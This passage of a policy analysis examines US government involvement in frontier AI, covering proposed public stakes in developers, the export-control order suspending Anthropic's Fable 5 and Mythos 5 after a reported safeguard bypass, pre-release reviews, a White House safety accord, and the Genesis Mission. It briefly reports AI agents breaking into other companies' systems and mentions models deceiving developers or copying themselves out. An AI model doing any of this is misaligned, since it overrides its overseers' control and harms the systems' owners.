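OpenAI raised the idea of government stakes with the White House more than a year before it became public. According to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026), the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 that would invest in AI developers and businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns to households. By July, Altman was suggesting that 5 percent stakes in leading developers go into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (Tom's Hardware) valued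 the stake in OpenAI at $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each US resident.

The best reason for such a fund, which Mallaby gives, is that AI may raise the income of people who own capital and reduce what workers can earn. The poorer half of Americans own only about 2.5 percent of the country's wealth. Shares would give them a claim on AI companies before most of the profits arrive.

Senator Bernie Sanders' bill of June 18 would give a public fund half of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. He wants the public to have control as well as money, arguing that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge and that the public "must have the ability to slow it down", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to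 the fund, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. The bill covers every class of share, so the fund would presumably receive an equivalent of the single share that gives Anthropic's founders most of the votes.

According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, seven commissioners would run the fund, including one expert in AI safety. Their representatives on company boards would have to promote public safety and other goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". This is much closer to government control over the pace of AI development than anything in Altman's plan. The bill is unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, as Roll Call (2026) noted.

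President Trump preferred voluntary stakes. On June 10 he predicted that the public would become "very rich" and said he would soon meet 12 or 15 executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans 'Very Rich'*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favored putting the shares in Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) found little enthusiasm in the industry outside OpenAI.

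Anthropic has proposed national wealth funds "with stakes in AI", according to the summary of Sanders's bill, but has not offered its own shares. In July, a source told Reuters that the company and the White House had not discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

Since then, neither the government nor any frontier developer appears to have announced a stake. The government kept buying into other industries. On October 22 it signed letters of intent for non-voting stakes in four companies, including two developing fusion power. Ehsan reports one count of 40 federal stakes and another of 43, and no agency publishes an official list. Anthropic's listing in November probably made a gift of shares harder, because the gift would dilute many new investors. At the offer price, 5 percent of the company would cost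 about $55 billion, six times what the government paid for its Intel shares.

### What 5 percent adds to 21 percent

Critics of these plans worry that a government with shares in AI companies would want them to grow quickly. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes this point and notes that even 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. But the government already has a financial interest in the companies' success, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent.

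Suppose a developer makes $100 before tax. The government takes $21 in tax, which leaves $79 for shareholders. If the government also owned 5 percent of the shares, it would have a claim on $3.95 of that, raising its total claim to $24.95. It would need about 27 percent of the shares to double its claim from $21.

Shares have one financial advantage over the tax because their price includes profits investors expect in the future. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. A company with no profits pays no profits tax, but 5 percent of OpenAI was already worth $42.6 billion.

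Future tax receipts also have a present value, although nobody trades them. If investors value OpenAI at $852 billion for the profits it will keep after paying the full 21 percent corporate tax, the tax is worth 21/79 as much, or about $226 billion. Deductions for past losses and investment would reduce that figure, perhaps by a lot, but even half of it would be more than twice the value of the proposed stake.

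A 5 percent stake would therefore add to an incentive the government already has. It might still change how officials behave, because a share price is easy to watch and boast about. Trump claimed on social media that the government's stake in the chipmaker GlobalFoundries was worth more than $2 billion, although Ehsan put it at about $1.8 billion. If a model delay made OpenAI's shares fall by 10 percent, the government's stake would visibly lose more than $4 billion in value that day, while nobody would notice the effect on future taxes.

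### Whether a shareholder would hurry

Unlike a tax on profits, a stake in one company also makes the government's return depend on which company succeeds. If OpenAI loses customers to Anthropic, the government can tax Anthropic's profits instead, but its OpenAI shares lose value.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Take a $42.6 billion stake in one of three equal developers. If all three wait a month, the stake loses 0.25 percent of its value, or about $107 million, because profits arrive later. If only the company in which the government owns shares waits, it also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize, and the loss is 2.75 percent, or about $1.2 billion. (These figures leave out the benefit of lower risk.)

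A government that wanted to protect its investment in one developer would have little reason to oppose a delay for the whole industry, but a much stronger reason to oppose a delay for that developer alone. This is a problem because US officials have tended to intervene one model at a time, as they did with Fable 5. Equal stakes in every developer, as Altman proposed, would remove most of the problem, since the other developers would gain most of what the delayed one lost.

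With enough votes, a shareholder in every developer could also slow the race. Suppose a public fund owns half of each of three developers, and each developer's other half belongs to a different private investor. Directors who weigh their owners' interests by votes would value a dollar earned by a competitor at half a dollar earned by their own company, because only the fund gains from the competitor's dollar. Adding this weight to Gan's formula lowers the racing hurdle from 8.25 to 2.25 percent a month. With 5 percent of the shares and votes in each company, the fund would lower the hurdle only to about 8.2 percent, and without votes it would have no effect.

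The American Action Forum objects to this kind of common ownership because federal directors with the same goals could coordinate companies that ought to compete. That is a serious objection when it comes to prices, but the main benefit of common ownership is that it could help companies coordinate on dangerous research. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competitive conduct, so an agreement among the companies to delay a model might be illegal even if every federal director supported it. The bill would be more useful for safety if it explicitly exempted such agreements.

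The bill would also create political pressure against delay. The fund would have to pay out 5 percent of its market value every year, starting at a little over $1,000 per person. If a slowdown cut AI share prices by 10 percent, everyone's payment would fall by about $100. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Mueller that he doesn't expect AI companies to pay normal dividends for a very long time, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold 5 percent of its holding each year, its half of each company would shrink to about 30 percent within ten years, along with its share of the votes.

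A small stake could encourage risk through a developer's lenders as well. Mallaby suspects that Altman wants investors to see the government as OpenAI's ally and to expect it to keep the company in business. Lichtenberg calls a stake in loss-making companies "a bailout in a blazer". A donated stake brings the company no cash, so it is not itself a bailout, but if lenders took it as a sign of a future rescue, it would have the same effect as any other expected bailout. To prevent this, Sanders's bill would forbid the fund from bailing out AI companies.

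### The regulator as owner

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) identifies the clearest conflict of interest. The government would have money at stake when it decided whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model, and it might treat a competitor's model more strictly. Officials were willing to find customers for Intel, so they could also be tempted to look for safety problems at Anthropic.

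Mike Masnick worries about the opposite abuse, in which officials use regulation to obtain shares. His Techdirt article *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes the plan as Trump "demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies". Tom's Hardware noted that reports of OpenAI's offer appeared days after the government delayed its GPT-5.6 model, and Mueller thought the June export controls on Anthropic might become a step toward a stake. There is no evidence that officials restricted either model to get shares. But when a government that wants a developer's shares also issues it a safety order, the developer, its competitors and the public have reason to doubt the motive.

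Masnick also asks how the government would keep the public from losing money if AI valuations fell. The public would lose money it had spent if the government had bought the shares, but only an unearned gain if companies had given them. Sanders's office claims that the companies would bear any losses, but this overlooks the payments that households would by then expect.

Adam Thierer rejects even small stakes as "soft" nationalization. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, whereas competition tests many approaches and discards the bad ones. He prefers broad taxes and general rules. He seems right about revenue. Congress could raise a profitable developer's tax rate from 21 to about 25 percent and collect as much as a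 5 percent stake would entitle the government to. His objection that officials would have to choose among companies applies less to Altman's plan, under which every leading developer would give the fund the same share.

Supporters can reply that an independent fund without voting rights would limit these conflicts. The officials who approve models would not hold the shares, and the fund could not tell a developer what to do. Hillman also suggests that managers insulated from politics could sell stakes gradually, avoiding the alarm that a sudden government sale would cause.

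An American AI fund would have a conflict of interest, because it would hold shares in a few companies that its own government has to supervise, and politicians would want its payments to rise. The usual examples of successful funds are misleading here. Norway's oil fund invests only abroad, so the Norwegian state does not regulate most of the companies it owns, and Alaska's fund spreads its money across many industries. An American fund could reduce the conflict by exchanging its AI shares for shares in the whole market, but the public would then give up much of the extra gain from AI that was the reason for the fund. Giving up its votes would also help, but the fund could then no longer use them to support caution.

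### Foreign governments as shareholders

Several foreign governments own stakes in American developers through their investment funds. MGX of Abu Dhabi invested in OpenAI in October 2024, and both MGX and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round for xAI that December. Qatar's fund invested in Anthropic in 2025, and GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. None of these funds is publicly reported to have a board seat or a say in when models are released.

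Investors without votes may still have some influence. In a 2025 memo to his staff, which Wired obtained, Amodei wrote that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf states soft power over Anthropic and make their later requests harder to refuse. He wanted their investment to be purely financial. This kind of influence weakens once a company can raise money elsewhere, as Anthropic now can on the stock market.

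OpenAI also agreed to a large data center project in Abu Dhabi. This is weak evidence that MGX's shares gave it control over OpenAI, because the emirate could also offer land, power and construction money.

US law helps keep these investors passive. Since 2018, the federal committee that screens foreign investment has been able to review even a small stake in a sensitive technology company if the investor gets a board seat, access to secret technical information or a role in important decisions. Foreign funds therefore show that a state can own shares in a developer without controlling it. They are a poor guide to how the US government would behave as a shareholder, because it can restrict a model, cancel a contract or contact a customer regardless of the rights its shares carry.

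### The five questions

1. *Who decides the pace and the release date?* The developer does if the stake is passive. With a veto over releases, the state can delay a model but cannot make the developer finish it sooner. With a veto over spending cuts, it can stop the developer from slowing down.
2. *Who bears the losses?* Under a passive stake, taxpayers can lose what they paid for the shares, and households can lose payments that depend on them. A golden share may cost the state nothing, so officials can use its veto without sharing the financial loss. In both cases the public bears most of the harm from a catastrophe.
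3. *Who can order a stop?* A passive shareholder cannot. The holder of a suitable veto can stop one company, but needs the same right in the others to stop the race.
4. *Is the rival to be beaten a company or a state?* With passive stakes, companies continue to compete with one another and set the pace, so there is no conversion. Vetoes could convert the race if the government used them to keep every leading developer from slowing down for fear of China.
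5. *Would a rival government answer with a program of its own?* A passive fund gives it little reason to, especially if the shares pay for household dividends. A veto is more likely to provoke a response, because foreign officials may not know whether its holder is using it to delay dangerous models or to keep developers racing.

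## Security mandates

On June 12, 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut down its two newest models worldwide, although the government owned no shares in the company. A state that issues such a security mandate takes on none of the developer's debts and gets none of its profits.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on June 9. They share an underlying model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, came with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Before the release, Anthropic's staff, the US and British governments and several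 private organizations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards.

Amazon researchers then reported a way around some of the safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, and made no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, Gizmodo reported.

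Lutnick's order barred only foreigners from using the models, but Anthropic had to cut off everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

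The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company argued that the reported bypass exposed no capabilities that other public models lacked, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence against its account.

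### How the models came back

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26 that restored access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners and for foreign employees of those partners and Anthropic. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos returned first even though it had fewer safeguards. This was probably because officials knew exactly which organizations would get Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

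For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and public access to Fable resumed the next day.

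Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). The order concerned people who might misuse the model, so he was not using the word in its usual technical sense.

It is hard to say how much the 18 days improved safety. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws as Fable, which suggests the gain was small. The company has since begun drafting a severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale scores how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June finding would score very low on the first measure. If officials adopted a scale like this and published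 a threshold, developers would know in advance which findings could keep a model off the market.

### Legal doubts

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells a company that it needs an export license for a particular activity. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters take effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation usually requires. Lawfare called the legal framework "facially plausible" and contrasted it with the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

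Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export controls, raises doubts about both. Someone who uses Fable over the internet receives answers, but not the model itself. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

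The second ground fits the order poorly. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in listed countries but barred all foreigners, including citizens of allies, and never explained which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

No court has settled these questions. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A restriction that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a judge rules on it, so the department can send another such letter without knowing whether the first was lawful.

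The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods. This objection is decisive for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. But Fable ran on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, and it became unavailable within hours. The government could easily stop everyone from using it, but could not separate foreigners from Americans, which the order required.

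### Early access for the government

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary government reviews of new models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the final version reduced the access requested from developers to 30 days, from 90 in an early draft.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with three steps:

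1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, for instance to protect critical infrastructure.

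A developer may offer at most thirty days, and may offer none. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or reviewers have too little time. It also describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes making systems act on human values, to AI security, which includes protecting them from attack. A model that was bad at hacking but good at deceiving its developers might not be covered.

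CAISI has its own agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give its parent agency their major new models before and after release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to share early versions, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Under the June order, however, the NSA decides which models count, and CAISI's parent agency is only consulted. The NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks, but its reported use of Mythos suggests it also wants such capabilities for itself, so it may care more about getting a dangerous model early than about delaying its release.

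On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The government cleared a broad release by July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that once developers had seen what happened to Anthropic, the process became voluntary in name only.

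The comparison to licensing seems largely right about the pressure on OpenAI, which could hardly ignore a request two weeks after the Fable order. But developers don't get the published criteria, the deadline for decisions or the way to appeal that a real licensing system would have. The government finished its review framework in early August but did not publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Trump to release it, so that outsiders could see how the government gets priority access to models.

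Anthropic and the Center for American Progress have similar proposals for Congress. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. The center would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the restriction.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The six companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, set up internal teams to check that the controls work, hire independent auditors and have an independent board committee oversee the results. They also promised to work to keep their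 AI from getting into computer systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Trump compared the accord to a constitution, but the companies face no penalty for breaking it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read the accord as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, which the accord isn't designed to do.

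A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force follows up on the accord. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, and they plan an early-warning system for breaches and hacks. However, Stan (2026) noted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they discussed no new rules at their first official meeting.

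In December, the companies agreed that each would form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They also agreed that by January 31, 2027, each would have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. No date has been set for completing an audit, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet every deadline before any audit is complete.

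### Audits without a speed limit

Gan uses his model to estimate how much it would help if the audits worked so well that they persuaded every developer to do much more safety research. The first row of the table is his baseline.

| Computing power spent on safety | Spent on stronger models when racing | Catastrophe when racing | Catastrophe under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 5.8 percent |
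| 10 percent | 58.9 percent | 67.5 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 25 percent | 75 percent | 53.6 percent | 4.1 percent |

When a quarter of their computing power goes to safety, the developers put the rest into stronger models and leave none for customers. No real company could do that for long, but it shows the direction of the incentive. More safety research makes each advance less dangerous, so a developer has less reason to delay it.

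The faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. By Gan's equations, the probability of catastrophe would have fallen to about 46 percent if the developers had raised their safety share to 25 percent and kept their research share at 50 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 53.6 percent. That is still a drop of 21 percentage points, which would be well worth having. But the accord does not require any particular amount of safety research, and in the model a common rule on speed lowers the probability far more, even if developers spend only 5 percent on safety.

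Gan does not model how well audits work. An auditor could do more good than these figures suggest by finding that a developer was about to lose control of a system and persuading the developer to stop, although the accord gives the auditor no power to require this.

### Theft by foreign states

A foreign intelligence service that copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. It may also learn enough to catch up with the developer. Protecting weights from criminals mostly takes good computer security, but keeping out a determined state is much harder.

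*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. It concludes that AI labs face state threats that no company can handle alone. A company can encrypt its weights and limit access to them, but it cannot collect intelligence on a foreign spy agency's plans, vet job applicants as thoroughly as a government can, or threaten another country with retaliation. The paper's top priority is a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. It also calls for governments to share classified warnings with labs and help pay for protection that makes no commercial sense for a single company.

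Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, so they could profit from parts of this advice. But their basic argument is sound. A company has little reason to spend billions preventing a theft that would mainly harm other people.

On June 5, Trump told defense, energy and intelligence officials to help the industry secure its data centers and AI technology. The Congressional Research Service suggests this could include joint testing and technical support.

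Better security can make it easier for a developer to be cautious. A developer that is a year ahead of its foreign rivals can spend some of that year on safety research, but only if those rivals can't steal its newest model. Some security measures also help protect against misaligned AI. For example, strict limits on the data that can leave a server make it harder for a spy to steal the weights and for an AI system to copy itself elsewhere. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend studying how AI systems could attack the computers they run on.

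### What secrecy costs

Strict security also keeps out people who might notice that something is wrong. As written, the June 12 letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees, including any safety researchers, from working with the two models. It would also have excluded the British government testers who had helped examine Fable before its release.

Secrecy makes it harder to check the government as well. Outside researchers cannot tell whether the NSA's classified tests measure the right things, or whether reviewers treat a friendly company and a critical one alike. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so outsiders may not be able to judge those. The Congressional Research Service points out that if federal agencies collect sensitive details about every leading model, their computers become a target for spies.

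Some of this secrecy is necessary, because publishing instructions for getting around a safeguard would help attackers, and publishing weights would let anyone copy the model. A government could keep those secret and still publish its criteria for restricting models, the results of alignment tests and summaries of incidents. It could also give independent researchers supervised access to models inside secure facilities.

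### Which orders slow what

Governments often give "national security" as the reason for quite different measures, which affect different parts of a developer's work.

| Purpose | What the state might require | What it slows most | What it mostly leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting foreign access | Licenses for foreign users and employees | Foreign sales, hiring and cooperation with foreign testers | Training by American staff |
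| Preventing theft | Secure buildings, vetted staff and strict controls on weights | Everyday research | The decision to release a model |
| Preventing misuse | Safeguards that pass tests before release | Public release | Training, and use inside the company |
| Preventing loss of control | Evidence that the developer can control a system before it trains or uses a stronger one | The research itself | Use of older, well-tested models |

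In the Fable case, officials were worried about misuse but used a tool meant to limit foreign access. This is why the order on foreign access ended only after Anthropic improved a safeguard against misuse by anyone.

None of the federal measures described here requires the evidence in the last row. A review before release also comes too late for some kinds of loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before a public release could have triggered a review. A rule about misalignment has to apply while a developer is training a model and using it internally.

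The design of a review also determines whether it slows the race. If every new model must wait exactly 30 days before release, a developer that finishes a month ahead of its rivals still releases a month ahead. By Gan's formula, the racing hurdle stays at 8.25 percent a month.

Now suppose the review lasts until the model passes, and a developer that finishes a month early by skipping safety work can expect two extra weeks in review. Skipping that work then gains it only half a month, which halves both the commercial advantage of finishing early and the benefit of earlier profits. The hurdle therefore falls by half, to about 4.1 percent. When a smaller prize lowered the hurdle to 4.5 percent in Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe fell to 49 percent. A review with this effect would need good tests and reviewers who could resist pressure to approve a model before it passed.

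### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Developers could also agree to slow down, but US antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to unreasonable restraints of trade. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed not to train a stronger model for six months, they would limit what they could offer customers.

Safety is not a reliable antitrust defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to compete on price because, it argued, low bids would lead to dangerous construction. The Court held that a group cannot justify such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. The Court also held, in a 1940 case about oil companies, that informal approval from officials doesn't provide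 immunity. Trump's signature on the accord would therefore give little protection to companies that used their meetings to agree on release dates.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. This theory looks weak if the plaintiffs have only public statements, because executives can favor a slowdown without agreeing with each other to slow down. But the case may make lawyers nervous about private talks on the subject. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

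Each position makes sense for a different kind of cooperation. Gan notes that under Justice Department guidance, qualifying research ventures and work on technical standards get a more lenient test, which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. Companies can probably share methods for detecting misalignment without a waiver, but they have much more reason to want one before discussing how long to delay a model.

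Congress could let AI developers coordinate by passing an antitrust exemption limited to dangerous research, with a ban on discussing prices. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. Officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody has tested whether the Act could cover a pause in AI research.

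Permission alone might not slow anyone down, however, because each developer would still have to trust or inspect the others. A government order avoids both problems if officials can check compliance, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement, and a cheater would face a penalty. But officials would then control the pace of the work and could later speed it up.

### The five questions

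1. *Who decides the pace and the release date?* The state can delay a release, while the developer still decides how fast to train. A mandate that limited training would give the state control of the pace as well, but the US government has not issued one.
2. *Who bears the losses?* Investors and customers bear the cost of a delay, and the state pays nothing. Officials may therefore restrict a model too readily, although they also face pressure from companies that want to release one. The public bears most of the harm if a dangerous model gets out.
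3. *Who can order a stop?* The Commerce Department stopped public access to two models within hours, though no court has confirmed that it had the authority. It did not order Anthropic to stop training, and the letter did not bind any other developer. A general rule could reach them all.
4. *Is the rival to be beaten a company or a state?* Developers still compete with one another. Lutnick cited a rule about foreign military intelligence, but keeping a tool from a rival state is different from racing it. The race would be converted if officials began to set release dates, or limits on training, according to how close China was to catching up.
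5. *Would a rival government answer with a program of its own?* It has little reason to respond to rules against misuse or misalignment, which also make its own citizens safer. Orders about foreign access are more provocative. The June letter cut off users in every other country, allies included, and any government that depends on American models now has a reason to want its own. China proposed export controls on some of its AI technology in October.

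## Research directed by the state

A government that directs research chooses the goal and the deadline, whereas one that buys a model leaves both to the developer. In November 2025, President Trump founded the Genesis Mission to direct research on scientific uses of AI. A year earlier, an official commission had urged Congress to direct research on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

A security mandate can only hold research back, but a state that sets deadlines can also rush it. How much risk researchers then take depends on who they are and who has the authority to delay the work.

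### Three designs

In the loosest design, the state names a goal and offers grants or prizes to anyone who pursues it. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert. No vehicle got farther than eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize, and five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005. DARPA set the date of each race but couldn't make any team enter or keep working. A prize for the first to finish gives competitors another reason to rush, which the state can avoid by instead paying every team that meets a standard, including a safety standard.

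In the second design, companies carry out a mission under contract. The state writes the specifications, pays as the work proceeds and sets the delivery dates. It can also pay for a delay, which nobody does for a company in a commercial race. But officials must know about a problem before they can decide to fund a delay, and a contractor that wants the next contract may prefer not to report it.

The third design is a government laboratory that builds models in competition with companies. The state directly controls the pace of its own project, but not the pace of the companies. Staffing may be the hardest part. *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) argues that plans of this kind overlook how hard it is for governments to attract and keep people whose skills companies also want.

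### The Genesis Mission

Trump founded the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, and put the Energy Department in charge. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the urgency of the effort to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission's core is a platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Scientists are to use it to train models for their own fields and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

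The order gave the energy secretary a series of deadlines.

| Time from the order | Task |
|---|---|
| 60 days | Propose at least 20 scientific and technological challenges |
| 90 days | Identify the computing resources available |
| 120 days | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 days | Review the robotic laboratories that could run AI-directed experiments |
| 270 days | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
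| One year, then annually | Report progress to the president |

None of these deadlines binds a company. The department published 26 challenges on February 12, 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, has also set more distant goals, including quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s (Axios, 2026, *What's next for the Genesis Mission*). He wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

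The order itself provided no funding. In December 2025 the department announced the first $320 million, largely for its national laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). Researchers then submitted more than 5,000 proposals, which Gil called a department record (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). By October 2026 the department had selected 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Large teams had to include a private partner.

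About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia committed the most of any company, $1 billion. AMD promised $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026).

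Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. "We are limited by funding", Gil told Wilkinson. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil has also denied reports that his office was diverting other research money to the mission.

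*Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that members of the administration compared the mission's scale to that of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The budgets do not support the comparison. NASA received more than 4 percent of federal spending at its peak in 1966, while the agencies' $5 billion for Genesis is less than 0.1 percent of current annual federal spending.

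### Whether Genesis trains frontier models

Genesis mostly applies AI that companies have already developed, but it also supports training new models. In May 2026 the department chose Reflection AI, a startup, to supply its 17 national laboratories with open-weight models, which scientists can examine and alter. Reflection had not yet released a frontier open-weight model, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

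In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced an open-weight model of its own, Genesis-Science-1. The developer Arcee secured the computing power and is training the model, while government scientists choose the problems, supply data and test the results. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a model with roughly a trillion parameters, or weights, planned for release by the end of 2026.

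That model is large, but size alone doesn't put it at the frontier. Public and private commitments to Genesis total about $7.5 billion, less than 1 percent of what Anthropic has promised its computing suppliers. The mission therefore has little effect on how soon the leading developers train their next models.

The project could still create risks, since it aims to let AI agents direct experiments. Arcee AI promises that people will stay in charge of anything that affects safety, security, publication or the amount of computing used, and that the system will never have open-ended access to the department's infrastructure. These limits are sensible, but they are only the company's promises. Trump's order requires cybersecurity and the vetting of users, but it does not require testing models for misalignment. Once Arcee publishes the weights, neither it nor the government can recall the model.

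### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the leading recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

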